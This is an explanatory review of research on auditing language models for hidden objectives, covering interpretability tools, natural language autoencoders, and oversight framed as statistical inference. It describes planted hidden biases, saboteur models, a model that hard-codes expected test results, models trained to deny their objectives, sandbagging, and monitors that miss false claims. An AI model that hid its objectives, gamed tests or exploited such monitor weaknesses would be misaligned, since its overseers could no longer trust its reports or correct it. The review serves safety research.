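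In one case, sparse autoencoders helped the agent find a model's hidden bias against AI regulation, which the model expressed only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found the bias in one run out of 16. With the autoencoder, it found the bias in eight, after seeing features about AI governance and regulation and asking about AI policy until the bias appeared. Two of the batch tools worked better on the same model, with 15 successful runs out of 16.

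Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having a language model judge whether their output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often didn't help the agent, for several reasons:

- The agent may not use the tool. It never asked for a raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it could have.
- A noisy tool can distract it. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to problems they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.
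- It may not know what the evidence means. In a model that fakes solutions by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

The agent that saw features about programming problems had the evidence but misread it, which is an example of wrong translation. When the agent never used a tool, it lacked the evidence that tool could have provided. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent with the same tools might use more of them and interpret the evidence better.

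The ten guesses also mean that the success rate doesn't measure false alarms. A much smaller study, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing. Even for such easy cases, zero false alarms on two models is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 78%, at 95% confidence.

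### Turning activations into text

A list of features still leaves much of the interpretation to the reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, which produce a written description instead. They work as follows:

1. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives the activations h from one word and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
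3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt.

Both copies first train on text summaries written by Claude, so that the descriptions start out readable. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This procedure does not require the description to be true. Suppose the verbaliser mentions King Jungjong whenever a text is about Korean court records. The reconstructor can learn that "Jungjong" means Korean court records and rebuild the activations well, even if the king never appears in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activations, not that it describes them correctly.

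Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested in several ways whether statements were true. The simplest was to check statements about the input against the input itself. Many were false, including invented quotations. Statements were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred over several words rather than appearing once. Deleting true statements also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for detecting false statements.

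Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two copies don't seem to rely on a code hidden in the wording. This test wouldn't catch the false reference to King Jungjong, because translation preserves it.

A stronger test is to edit the description and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that promised a reward for even numbers. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. Odd answers then became more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This is good evidence that the descriptions had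 captured something the model was using, but the behaviour was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

Nobody can check some beliefs directly, so the researchers changed the circumstances and looked for the expected change in the descriptions. They sampled 50 words from each transcript and looked for descriptions suggesting that the model thought it was in a test. They found at least one in 4% of ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic. In ten of 16 evaluations, they found at least one in more than 5% of the transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. The descriptions can therefore help compare evaluations, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of being tested.

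Later work is less favourable. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a monitor could distinguish the description of one conversation's activations from descriptions of others in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent description of the same activations with one, two or four false claims, the monitor preferred the true description in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is close to what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

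Researchers also disagree about the effect of more training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, but Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased. Chen proposes training against the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single reconstruction. This limited the increase on three families of models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran tests that included catching a model that has silently made something up. Scores on all their tests improved early in training, but long training could harm some auditing skills.

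Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the method helped agents audit the model that pleases reward models. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions and found the behaviour labelled as a known reward-model bias. Agents could do this without access to the training data, whereas a sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text didn't reliably help. But descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits and not reward models, so an auditor who had chosen that layer would probably have missed the objective.

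### Finding the target before the action

Ideally, an overseer would learn what a model is trying to bring about before it acts. One proposal is to read the target from the model's internals, since a system can't select actions that lead to a target unless something inside it distinguishes those actions from others. A thermostat has to store the temperature it is meant to maintain, and a planner has to compare possible outcomes with its goal. An overseer that could read the target could stop an agent before the outcome occurs, even when each step looks harmless.

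The argument is conceptual, and the closest evidence in language models comes from an experiment in which Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the model's activations at the end of that line, before it had written any of the second, mentioned "rabbit", the word it later used as the rhyme. When they replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the descriptions and altered the activations to match, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts.

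The rhyme example is limited evidence about plans that take days, because the researchers knew roughly what to look for and where, and the target was a single word. The general argument shows that information about the target exists somewhere, but not that it is in one place or readable. A model with 47 trained habits could steer its answers towards what reward models supposedly like without representing "please the reward model" anywhere. If an agent takes its target from a file it reads halfway through a job, the target isn't inside the model when the job begins.

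An overseer can't tell whether a target is acceptable just by reading it. "Remove the old records" might be what the user asked for, or it might destroy the only copy.

### Oversight as statistical inference

An overseer can ask which experiments on the model would expose a target, instead of looking for the target directly. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI oversight, proposes to train an assistant for this. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* hypothesizes that any well-defined oversight question can become a question of Bayesian inference about the results of a program. The program may prompt the model, retrain it, change its activations and call other models as judges.

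For a hidden objective, the program takes a candidate goal and a description of situations in which the model might pursue it. One language model writes tasks that fit the description, the model under investigation responds, and another language model judges the responses. The program then reports whether the model advances the goal in more than 60% of cases, and whether it denies pursuing it in more than 60% when asked directly. Call these results "acts" and "denies". The question of whether the model has an objective it wouldn't admit to becomes a question about which goals and situations are likely if both are true:

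P(goal, situations | acts, denies) ∝ P(goal, situations) × P(acts, denies | goal, situations).

Transluce wants to train the assistant on about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, or a billion examples. The assistant would see the program and the results "acts: true, denies: true", and learn to predict the goal and situations that produced them. Anyone could check a suggested answer by running the program. The assistant would do the hard part, which is finding a goal worth testing.

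Transluce supports the hypothesis by writing programs for several oversight questions, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and treating users differently based on who they are. This shows that the questions can be written as programs, but not that a trained assistant would find good answers to them. Transluce also acknowledges that unnatural choices of training inputs could lead to poor inferences, because those inputs set the prior P(goal, situations).

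It argues that the training data can never be wrong, because each result comes from actually running the program. The data does correctly record what the program reported, but the judge may still misunderstand the goal. Suppose the candidate goal is "please reward models" and the model adds chocolate to a recipe. A judge that hasn't read the fictional Oxford paper has no reason to count the chocolate as progress towards that goal. A narrower goal, "get chocolate into recipes", would pass the test, but the assistant would then have identified only a habit, not the objective behind it. As with a formal proof, an overseer still has to check that the condition being tested matches the question they want answered.

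### Are planted objectives easier to find?

Nearly all the success rates above come from planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than anything ordinary training produces. AuditBench raises this concern, citing research showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a natural objective might emerge more diffusely. In the original auditing game, the auditors knew there was something to find, and the training data even contained a fictional paper that explained the objective. An objective that nobody planted is unlikely to come with such a document.

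Planting objectives lets researchers measure how often an audit misses, which they can't do without a known answer, but the measured rate may not apply elsewhere. A stronger defense of planted objectives is that builders can make them harder to find, as AuditBench's 22.2% on its most difficult models shows. The readable traces also seem to be partly due to overfitting, and mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removes most of them. Planted cases may be harder than natural ones in one respect, because their builders trained the models specifically to deny their objectives. But no one knows which kind of planted model most resembles a natural case, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds.

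Some evidence also comes from problems that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions of the activations referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the vodka with champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in its original language, and then found such examples.

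The researchers inferred the cause of a real model's fault from its activations, and the training data confirmed the inference. But the fault was a visible habit with a fairly simple cause, and they already had transcripts that showed the habit. They would have much less evidence to start from if an objective rarely affected a model's answers.
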